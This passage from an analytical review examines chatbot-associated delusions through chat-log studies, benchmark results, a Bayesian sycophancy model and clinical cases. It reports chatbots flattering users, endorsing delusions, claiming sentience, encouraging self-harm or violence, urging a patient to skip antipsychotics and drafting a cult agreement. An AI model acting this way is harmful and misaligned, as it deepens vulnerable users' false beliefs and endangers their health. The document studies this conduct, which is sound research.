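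The two versions make different predictions. If agreement drives the delusion, a chatbot that firmly and consistently disagrees should do much less harm than a sycophantic one. If the form of the relationship drives it, a warm, tireless chatbot should remain risky even when it disagrees. Brosnahan and Lipińska offer a philosophical argument without data, so they cannot show which prediction is right. They also rely on a theory that the brain's two hemispheres attend to the world differently to explain why fluent text can override doubt. This is the most speculative part of their argument, and the rest does not depend on it.

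They also use "delusion" broadly, for a range that starts with users who treat a chatbot as someone to relate to. Most of those users are not delusional in the psychiatric sense. A woman who thanks ChatGPT and feels understood by it is not deluded, and she would probably agree at once that it is a program.

### Whether folie à deux is the right comparison

Nielsen and Osler reject the comparison. In folie à deux, they argue, a person with a real psychosis passes a delusion to someone who is merely credulous. If the chatbot takes the first role, we have to attribute psychosis to a machine, and the user, who may end up in hospital, is more than credulous. They conclude that the comparison may be "more figurative than accurate".

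The first half of this objection does not apply to Dohnány and colleagues, who explicitly avoid claiming that chatbots have beliefs. The second half is correct about Lasègue and Falret's 1877 account, but that account does not describe human pairs well either. Many secondaries have another psychiatric disorder, and some stay deluded long after separation. A seriously ill user would be in the same position as those secondaries.

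A more serious difficulty with the comparison is identifying who passes the delusion to whom. In a March 2026 column that appears on QOSHE as *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause "Digital Folie à Deux"*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre recalls a mother with schizophrenia and her ten-year-old son, whom he met during his training. The mother based her delusions on her own experiences, while the boy, who had few other contacts, believed and repeated what she told him. Pierre sees one similarity to the chatbot cases, in that both mainly involve delusions. But after reading the chat logs of people who became deluded, he finds that user and chatbot build the delusion together, with no clear primary or secondary. Some users also push back against replies meant to discourage it.

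Augustin and colleagues similarly treat folie à deux as a metaphor for what can happen when nobody disagrees, since no dominant partner hands the user a finished delusion. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) call a digital folie à deux perhaps the closest, though incomplete, analogy in the existing classification of disorders.

Writers who compare chatbot use to folie à deux have also changed what the term means. Dohnány and colleagues define it as a condition in which two people "share and mutually reinforce the same delusion". *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models conversations between users and chatbots, describes it as a vulnerable person's first false belief growing stronger through interaction. The older literature would call that person the primary, and it tried to explain why anyone else came to share the belief.

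This change makes the comparison fit better, but the human cases then support it less. Mutual reinforcement is the part of folie à deux that matters most for chatbots, and it is one of the least studied in people. Psychiatrists have documented many secondaries who adopted a belief, but they have much less evidence that a secondary's agreement makes the primary more deluded. The Geneva daughter's visits seemed to have this effect on her mother, and Mentjox and colleagues argued for two-way influence, but no review has measured it.

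Pierre also points out that some users have formed online groups that treat these delusions as a kind of spiritual awakening, a movement that reporters call "spiralism". Members of these groups have other people who share their belief, as well as a chatbot that agrees with it. If the groups grow, psychiatrists may have to ask whether they count as a subculture, because the American manual does not treat a subculture's accepted beliefs as delusions.

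### An old illness with new subject matter

Another objection is that people with psychosis have always built the technology of their day into their delusions. Nielsen and Osler cite James Tilly Matthews, who believed around 1810 that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him, and a patient in 1885 who described people using a machine to put disturbing images into his head. Around 2003, psychiatrists debated whether patients who felt they had become webcams had a new kind of psychosis. Stompe and colleagues called it "old wine in new bottles", arguing that the psychosis was not new.

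The argument relies on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. Grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions are forms that occur in many illnesses. The surrounding culture supplies the content, such as whether the persecutor is a Jesuit, a satellite or a chatbot. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, similarly notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their time into their delusions for more than a century.

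This is a good argument against creating a new diagnosis but a much weaker one for chatbots having no effect, because chatbots reply to people and no real loom ever replied to Matthews. Morrin makes this point in Scientific American, and Augustin and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that delusions *about* technology are giving way to delusions that people build *with* it. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review from August 2026, distinguishes between kinds of AI. Recommendation algorithms fit beliefs about surveillance because they seem to know what a person is thinking. A chatbot answers in ordinary language, so it is easier to believe that it has intentions.

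Data on how many people become deluded, and for how long, could help decide between these views. If chatbots supply only the content of delusions, the topics should change but the number of cases should not. If chatbots help cause delusions, there should be more cases, or cases should last longer. Nielsen and Osler suspect that so many people now use chatbots that cases would already have risen noticeably if chatbots could induce psychosis in healthy users.

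That would rule out a large effect but not a small one. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 100,000, that would mean 8,000 people among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025. This would be a great deal of harm from one product, but the cases would be scattered across many countries and hard to distinguish from psychosis with other causes.

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues note that the estimate has no outside validation. Brosnahan and Lipińska add that it does not show whether the signs began before or after the person started using the chatbot. Any group of 800 million people will include many with psychosis or mania, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it.

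### Whether "psychosis" is the right word

The press settled on "AI psychosis", but many researchers dislike the name. The simplest complaint is that the reported cases mostly involve delusions alone. Au Yeung and colleagues compared them with the main symptoms of psychosis and found few hallucinations and little disordered thought. Users did withdraw from people, but they were intensely sociable with the chatbot. Some let it make decisions for them and were glad to do so, unlike patients who feel that an outside force is controlling them. (Au Yeung and colleagues say that some of these patterns come partly from their own interpretation of the cases.)

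The term "AI psychosis" is imprecise for these cases, but a lack of hallucinations does not make it clearly wrong. A person can be psychotic without hallucinating, as in delusional disorder.

A better complaint is that the term "AI psychosis" is too broad. *The Psychogenic Machine*, an earlier paper by Au Yeung and others, defined it to include any psychiatric symptom that began or worsened after heavy chatbot use. Nielsen and Osler object that an anxious person who worries more and sleeps less after using a chatbot would qualify, even though she knows what is real. People also use the label for intense attachment to a chatbot, and for suicides in which nobody has reported a delusion. These harms may be just as serious but need different help.

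Another problem with the term "AI-induced psychosis" is that it presents AI as the cause. Nielsen and Osler compare it to "job loss psychosis". Losing a job may contribute to an illness, but hardly anyone would name the illness after it. They also suspect that many of the patients have acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly and usually clear up within weeks. If so, a patient who recovers soon after giving up a chatbot might have recovered just as soon while still using it.

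Some researchers defend the name, at least as a practical tool. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a familiar label could remind doctors to ask about chatbots and help researchers count cases, much as official recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming. Nielsen and Osler concede that an alarming phrase puts pressure on companies, but they doubt that the pressure lasts. By their account, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after public criticism, then made it friendlier again within weeks when users complained that it was cold.

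The label could also harm the people it describes. Users may hide their conversations from family and doctors for fear of being called psychotic, and Au Yeung and colleagues warn that some may interpret their own experiences through a term they came across online or in a chat. Most of these researchers now prefer a term that implies only an association. Morrin and colleagues use "AI-associated delusions", and Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis". Hudon and Stip keep the popular phrase, but only as a descriptive label.

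### Other explanations from 2026

Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral" with three parts: linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot adopts the user's vocabulary and sentence structure; hyperpersonalized generation, in which it produces new material from the user's history and ideas; and sycophancy. When Soelberg asked ChatGPT to examine a receipt from a Chinese restaurant, it sycophantically agreed that the receipt needed analysis. It then supposedly found references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, which agreement alone would not have produced.

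Elaboration of this kind is a useful addition because it shows how a chatbot could contribute ideas as well as approval. It also suggests that making chatbots less flattering might not be enough if they still develop whatever ideas a user brings. The evidence for alignment is more ambiguous. In one set of 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, chatbots adapted their wording to users more than users adapted to them. If anything, that makes the user the leading partner, at least in style. The models were old, and nobody has shown that closer alignment makes delusions more likely. Augustin and colleagues regard their proposal as compatible with Dohnány and colleagues' loop, so it refines that account more than it competes with it.

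Augustin and colleagues also distinguish, following Flathers and colleagues, between a chatbot that worsens an existing illness (an "amplifier") and one that sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person (a "catalyst"). Research on reasoning in schizophrenia may be relevant to the first group, but they think conspiracy beliefs and cults are better comparisons for the second. A single explanation may therefore fail because it covers two different kinds of case.

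In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a provisional mechanism that combines the user's vulnerabilities and habits of use with sycophancy and "hallucination" (false information that a model generates). In this mechanism too, the chatbot can introduce a false claim, which the user then adopts.

Nielsen and Osler's own proposal, "existential drift", is further from folie à deux. They argue that our sense of what is real depends on living among people who see the same world from other positions and sometimes correct us. A chatbot can feel like such a person, but it has no position of its own. A user may therefore believe he is still in touch with a shared world while his world becomes more and more private. This could happen before he has any particular false belief, and it need not end in psychosis. The idea may describe the experience well,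 but it will be hard to test until researchers can measure the drift separately from the beliefs that are supposed to follow it.

All of these explanations depend on the chatbot's replies making a difference. *The Dynamics of Delusion* sets out the alternative, that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied. A transcript full of encouragement doesn't rule this out, because contradicting a delusion often fails, and a user who received sensible replies might have become just as ill. To test it, researchers have to compare how users' beliefs change after different replies, which they can't do with the press reports or a simulation without people.

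## Whether user and chatbot reinforce each other: chat logs, tests and a formal model

Chatbot users have a dated record of who said what, which couples or sisters who share a delusion rarely leave. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067.

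A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which a user's false belief grows with the chatbot's participation. To describe these conversations, the researchers drew up 28 codes, or labels, for things a message can do, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then applied the codes to every message.

| What the message does | Share of that side's messages |
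|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% |

Each figure is an average of the 19 people's individual rates. If their messages were pooled instead, one person with 121,415 messages would supply almost a third of the data.

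Moore and colleagues also report that more than 80% of chatbot messages contain at least one marker of sycophancy, although the caption to their chart gives the figure as more than 70%. The share is high partly because the category is broad. It includes restating what someone has said, which good therapists often do.

Some codes are also more reliable than others. Human raters checked a sample of 560 messages and agreed with Gemini on 13 of the 14 it had marked as claims of sentience, 8 of the 12 it had marked as a user's delusion, and only 4 of the 13 it had marked as grand significance. The 21.2% figure for sentience is therefore probably about right, but the 37.5% for grand significance may be far too high.

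These rates don't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users. The 19 people came forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of a delusion. The study also had no comparison group. If GPT-4o also affirmed most of what contented users wrote, which seems likely, the 65% rate can't explain why these users became deluded and others did not.

The rates for the most dangerous exchanges come from very few messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and only two people sent more than four of them. Moore and colleagues give two different rates for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, a third and 17%. The second looks like an error, because it nearly matches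 the rate at which the chatbot *discouraged* violence.

### Order and length

Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This is consistent with the chatbot following the user's lead, but the baseline is an average over everything in the logs, including conversations about work. Romantic messages come in clusters, so one from either side will tend to have others near it, regardless of who started.

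Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point, and for over 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but accept that the messages could equally result from heavy use.

Differences between people could also produce this pattern, because the calculation pools all 19 users. Someone who treats a chatbot as a lover may have longer conversations and send more romantic messages than someone who discusses physics theories with it, even if the romantic messages don't make any conversation longer.

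### Users move chatbots

How users influence chatbots is the easiest part of the loop to test, because a researcher can repeat the same conversation with a model as often as she likes, changing one thing at a time, without putting a patient at risk.

*The Psychogenic Machine* tested eight widely used models on 16 scripted conversations. A clinician wrote and checked the scripts, each with 12 user messages that led from loneliness or curiosity to a plan based on a delusion. The scripts came in pairs, with the user stating the delusion and the plan openly in one and only hinting at them in the other. Another model scored each reply from the fourth message on, giving 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it neither confirmed nor denied it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated.

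The average score was 0.91, slightly on the cautious side of neutral, although the paper describes it as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. The scores varied so widely that many replies must have been close to one extreme or the other. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 0.26, followed by GPT-5 with 0.42. GPT-4o scored 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 1.34.

Replies to hints scored worse than replies to open statements, averaging 1.07 against 0.76. After hints, the models also suggested professional or social support about half as often, in an average of 1.55 of six possible replies compared with 2.89. In one script that relied on hints, the user seems to be planning a cult. A model warned him that cutting members off from outside ties was harmful, but then drafted the membership agreement he asked for, under which members would pool their assets.

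The user's wording clearly changes the replies, but a more openly deluded user doesn't always get more delusional replies. In Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, paranoid messages tended to draw paranoid replies, while in these scripts the plainest statements of a delusion drew the most caution, presumably because developers had trained the models to recognise them. A real user whose belief grows slowly may be more like the scripted user who only hints at a delusion.

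*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of scripts. It draws on 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. At each user message, a model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed the behaviour being measured. The table gives the percentage of replies that did, for some of the models tested.

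| | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

All the models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but this comparison makes them look better than they are. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and even it did far better when retested. The researchers had picked these parts of the conversations because the original replies were bad, so almost any new reply would look like an improvement. The retest also lacked any stored memory and hidden instructions the original product had used.

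The repeat run of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. Compared with that run, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were much less likely to endorse a delusion, Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly less likely, and Grok 4.20 was more likely. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a good score on one behaviour doesn't reliably predict a good score on another.

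Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Companies have released newer models since these tests, but those models would need to take the same test to show whether they score better.

More reasoning before a reply did not clearly help either. One user wanted to travel the world telling people the story of the chatbot's "inception". A larger Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but it treated the exchange as fiction and replied as a being of love whose mission was to travel with her. The user may have been serious. Moore and colleagues' logs include one person who started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

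The best evidence that a conversation changes a chatbot's behaviour comes from varying how much of it the model receives. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 an extra 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. These figures come from somewhat different cases, because some conversations were too short to supply the extra messages. In a broader analysis, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after allowing for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

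That is good evidence of causation, since the researchers controlled the text. But the user may not be responsible for the whole effect, because the chatbot wrote half of any earlier conversation.

All these scores may also differ from what users see, because automated tests, including those in *DelusionEval*, normally go through the API, the connection that software developers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in behaviour between models reached through the API and the chat product. In the chat product, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, though updated models still reinforced them substantially.

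### Chatbots move users, but by how much?

To learn whether chatbots influence people, researchers need people whose messages or beliefs can change in response to what the chatbot says. A scripted user has no beliefs to change, and the real users in *DelusionEval* had already written their next message before the new model replied.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* looks for this influence in the same 19 people's logs. Its statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message, it adds up three things:

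log-odds of a delusional message = the user's baseline + a push from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + a push from the user's own

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding to them multiplies the odds. Each delusional message creates a push that fades by a fixed proportion every turn. If delusional messages come quickly enough, their pushes add up because the earlier ones haven't fully faded. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

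When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model and fitted it again, it predicted the logs much less well, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The researchers also estimated the strength of each kind of influence.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has gone | Average push across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
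| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on his or her own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

The strengths and pushes are in log-odds, so an average push of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and one of 1.09 by about 3.

Users therefore have a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The paper describes the chatbot's effect on users as longer-lasting, but this is true only by comparison, since half of that effect is gone in less than one turn. The chatbot's effect on itself lasts longest. Its earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so a delusional reply makes another more likely, and each one can influence the user again. Reducing the chatbot's flattery would not be enough to fix this problem.

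A single delusional message has a small effect on the next one. By a rough calculation, one from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21% in a conversation that had been free of delusional messages. One from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. Both estimates assume that the effect has already faded for one turn when the next message arrives, as the paper's figures on how these effects spread suggest.

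Even this may overstate the chatbot's influence. The method tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's, but a third factor, such as the topic, can also produce that pattern. If a conversation turns to the user's theory of time travel, both sides will write delusional messages until the subject changes, even if neither is persuading the other.

The labelling could add to the problem, because the model that labelled each message also saw the three before it, to help with ambiguous wording. If a user wrote only "yes, exactly" after a delusional reply, the label could depend on the chatbot's words. The paper acknowledges that its labels contain errors and describe what people wrote rather than what they believed. It also leaves out replies that corrected the user, so it can't show whether those would have helped.

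Controlled experiments avoid the third-factor problem because the researchers decide which chatbot each person talks to. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which more than 3,000 people discussed political topics with chatbots. After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect.

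This is the strongest evidence that agreement from a chatbot changes what people think, but it concerns ordinary political opinions after a short chat. Delusions may respond differently, because a deluded person, by definition, does not become less certain when contradicted, even a little, as someone might about gun control when a chatbot disagrees.

The participants also tended to see the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as biased. This mistake matters because agreement is weaker evidence when the other party gives it readily.

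### What five agreements are worth

Imagine a user who thinks there is a 10% chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He tells a chatbot, and it agrees. Bayes' rule says how far this should move him:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the agreement is if the idea is true than if it is false. If he treats agreement as three times as likely when he is right as when he is wrong, each agreement triples his odds. They start at 1 to 9, and after five agreements they are 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, which makes him about 96% sure.

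If the chatbot would have agreed anyway, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his confidence should stay at 10%. Most chatbots are probably somewhere in between. For example, a chatbot might agree automatically half the time and judge the idea the other half, agreeing in 60% of those cases if the idea is true and 20% if it is false. It would then agree with 80% of true ideas and 60% of false ones, so each agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.33.

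| Agreements | He treats each as honest (ratio 3) | Half are automatic (1.33) | All are automatic (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 13% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 21% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 26% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 32% | 10% |

His arithmetic in the first column is correct, and his only mistake is his estimate of the chatbot. But even that column assumes that the five agreements are separate judgements, when after the chatbot has agreed once, its earlier agreement is part of the conversation it responds to.

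A dependent human secondary creates the same problem. If the son in Kerala would have accepted his mother's story about the neighbours whether or not it was true, his agreement was no evidence for it. A primary who knows that the secondary is afraid of losing them has good reason to discount the agreement, but it is hard to admit that one's own child or sister might be agreeing for that reason.

### A model of the whole conversation

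Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extend this reasoning to a conversation in which the user's growing belief also changes what the chatbot tells her. Their example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion. The more strongly she believes vaccines are dangerous, the more often she says so. At 70% belief, she says it in 70% of rounds.
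2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false. The sycophancy setting, π, is the share of replies that are sycophantic.
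4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial. Each reply therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 settings of π. They count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the simulated user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. If she starts at 50%, that takes 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it, because each one multiplies her odds by 1.5. Twelve of them raise the odds from even to about 130 to 1, and 99% certainty requires 99 to 1.

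Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (the settings imply a rate below 1%), but half of the conversations with a fully sycophantic one ended in a spiral. A fully sycophantic chatbot gives the user no real information, so she becomes sure of whichever view she happens to favour early on, which is the wrong one half the time. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot, and at π = 0.5 it works out at roughly 30%.

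A chatbot that made false claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every setting above zero. The sycophantic chatbot caused more because its false claims supported whichever way the user already leaned.

It is uncertain how sycophantic real chatbots are in this sense. Chandra and colleagues cite a study that puts π between 50% and 70% for leading models. *The Psychogenic Machine* cites the same study for a much lower figure, 14.66%, which counts only cases where the model deferred to the user and ended up with a wrong answer. The lower figure seems more relevant to delusions, though the study tested academic and medical questions.

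The first remedy tested was a chatbot that couldn't lie but could still choose which true fact to report. This reduced spirals but didn't prevent them, and their rate still rose with π. If a user is already nearly sure that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports this 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts fits, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so she drifts further from the truth without hearing anything false. At full sycophancy, the settings imply a spiral rate of about 15%.

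Fact-checking and citing sources can make each of a chatbot's statements more reliable but still leave the user with a one-sided selection of facts.

The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She then estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies, while also estimating whether vaccines are safe. Spirals became much rarer at every setting, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the rate fell again, because the user could tell that a chatbot that agreed with nearly everything was sycophantic.

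With both remedies, the rate was still lower than for unwarned users, but at π = 0.2 and above it was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A truthful sycophant misled the warned user more often than a lying one did. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths give the user fewer signs of sycophancy to notice.

The phrase "Even in ideal Bayesians" makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The high rates all come from the user who wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. If the warned user starts at 50% and her beliefs about the possible chatbots are accurate, Bayes' rule implies that she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged across those chatbots. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small rates matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

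Real users may also respond to a warning less sensibly than the modelled user does. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases were widely reported. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. The researchers also cite several studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

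The model's user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot, so the model can't show how much a sceptical friend would help. She also never has a delusion in the psychiatric sense, because even at 99% confidence she would follow the evidence back to the truth if it changed. The model explains how a sane and careful person could end up badly wrong, but not why a person would stay wrong after the evidence changes.

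### Does the loop grow?

As with Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, influence in both directions does not by itself mean that the loop grows. Chandra and colleagues show that it can grow when a trusting user has no other source of information. Chat logs are needed to determine whether this happens in real conversations.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* presents its results as evidence of amplification, but its main comparison tests whether the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's. They could do so even if the two sides' influence on each other always died down. The published averages roughly suggest that it usually does. In a conversation with no recent delusional messages, a new one from either side directly leads to about 0.3 or 0.4 further delusional messages, counting both sides and all later turns. Because that is less than one, the effect should usually fade.

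The loop is stronger when delusional messages are already frequent, because their effects add up. The averages also hide differences between people, and a few of the 19 may well have been in a self-sustaining loop. But for a typical user in this group, something besides the exchange of messages seems to have kept bringing the delusion back, perhaps a subject the user returned to each evening, the chatbot's stored memory or a worsening illness.

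Better evidence would require an experiment. *The Dynamics of Delusion* rules one out as unethical, and it would be unethical to make a chatbot more sycophantic and wait for users to become deluded. Testing a less sycophantic chatbot raises fewer objections. Before releasing such a version to everyone, a company could give it to a random half of its users and compare how often each half goes on to write delusional messages. If the loop matters, the difference between the groups should widen as conversations get longer.

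## Who starts the delusion: patients, vulnerability and the dominant role

A delusion can grow in a conversation whoever had it first. To call one partner the primary, though, we have to know where the delusion began. When the partner is a chatbot, there are three possibilities:

- The user brings the delusion, and the chatbot gives way to it.
- The chatbot makes a false claim, and a trusting user accepts it.
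- The user and the chatbot build the delusion together.

A user who brings the delusion to the chatbot is the primary, and the chatbot takes the place of a compliant secondary. A user who accepts the chatbot's claim is the secondary. If the user and the chatbot build the delusion together, neither label fits.

A more accurate chatbot would protect users who believe false claims, but it would do less for someone who is already deluded. That person needs a chatbot that doesn't give in and a doctor who looks for the illness behind the belief.

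### What to look for in a chat log

| | Where the claim first appears | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The user brings it | In the user's message, stated as fact | Replies may doubt it at first, then agree |
| The chatbot introduces it | In a reply, without a leading question | The user asks about it, then repeats it as true |
| They build it together | The user supplies a theme, and replies add particulars | The user adopts the particulars and adds more |

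A user may first mention an idea in a question or a piece of fiction, without believing it. A doctor therefore needs at least three dates: when the claim first appeared, when the user began to treat it as settled, and when sleep, speech or behaviour first changed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk builds over days or weeks, which is a good reason to read the whole log and not only the worst reply.

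The clearest sign that a chatbot contributed to a delusion is a detail that first appears in the chatbot's replies and that the patient later repeats to a doctor. Even then, the patient may have gotten it from another chat or from a friend.

Sometimes it is clear, even without a chat log, that the user's delusion came before the chatbot's agreement. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media carried coded messages about his "mission". He was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic.

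Chatbots seem to give way like this often. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that all three tested versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to prompts that expressed psychotic ideas.

The 13-year-old girl whom Aquilina described comes closest to the classic secondary. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time she reached hospital, she had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her messages went back three months, while her insomnia and confusion had lasted only a week, so the chatbot's claims may well have come before the illness. But she had chosen the subject of ancestors herself. She also had a low fever and cold symptoms, and her confusion came and went, so her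 illness may have had a physical cause.

### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who tried to use ChatGPT to reach her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She had depression, an anxiety disorder and ADHD, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic.

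Her doctors read her logs, and their account gives this order of events:

1. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also asked whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".
2. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and told it to use "magical realism energy".
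3. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life".
4. As her conviction grew, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".
5. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

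She raised the central idea herself after losing a night's sleep, which makes her the primary for the core of the delusion. The chatbot's replies then added details, so she and the chatbot developed the rest together.

The remark about resurrection tools was partly true, because software can imitate a dead person's style from old messages. A true statement close to her hopes may have encouraged her more than an obvious falsehood, much as selected truths mislead the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model.

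Three months later she fell ill again, which allows a rough comparison with the earlier episode. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had lost sleep while travelling, and she was again having long conversations with ChatGPT. This time the model was GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The delusion about her brother returned anyway, with little encouragement from the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was merely coincidental.

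It only partly supports that reading. She had held the belief before, and a delusion may return more easily than it first forms. She also now believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. A less agreeable chatbot did not prevent her relapse, though it may have affected what her delusions were about.

Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped to form her first delusions. The log supports this for the content of the delusions. But we can't tell from it whether she would have become psychotic that week without ChatGPT, since she was on a stimulant and had slept little or not at all for two nights.

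### The man who uploaded his diary

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a patient of the Danish psychiatrist Klaus Munkholm who had fewer obvious risks. He was in his twenties, used no drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness, but he was under stress from his master's thesis, a foot injury and illness in the family.

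He had used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks. Three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he said later. He wrote to it more and more, and over four weeks came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement as old as the universe. He thought he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025, and he contacted several politicians about it.

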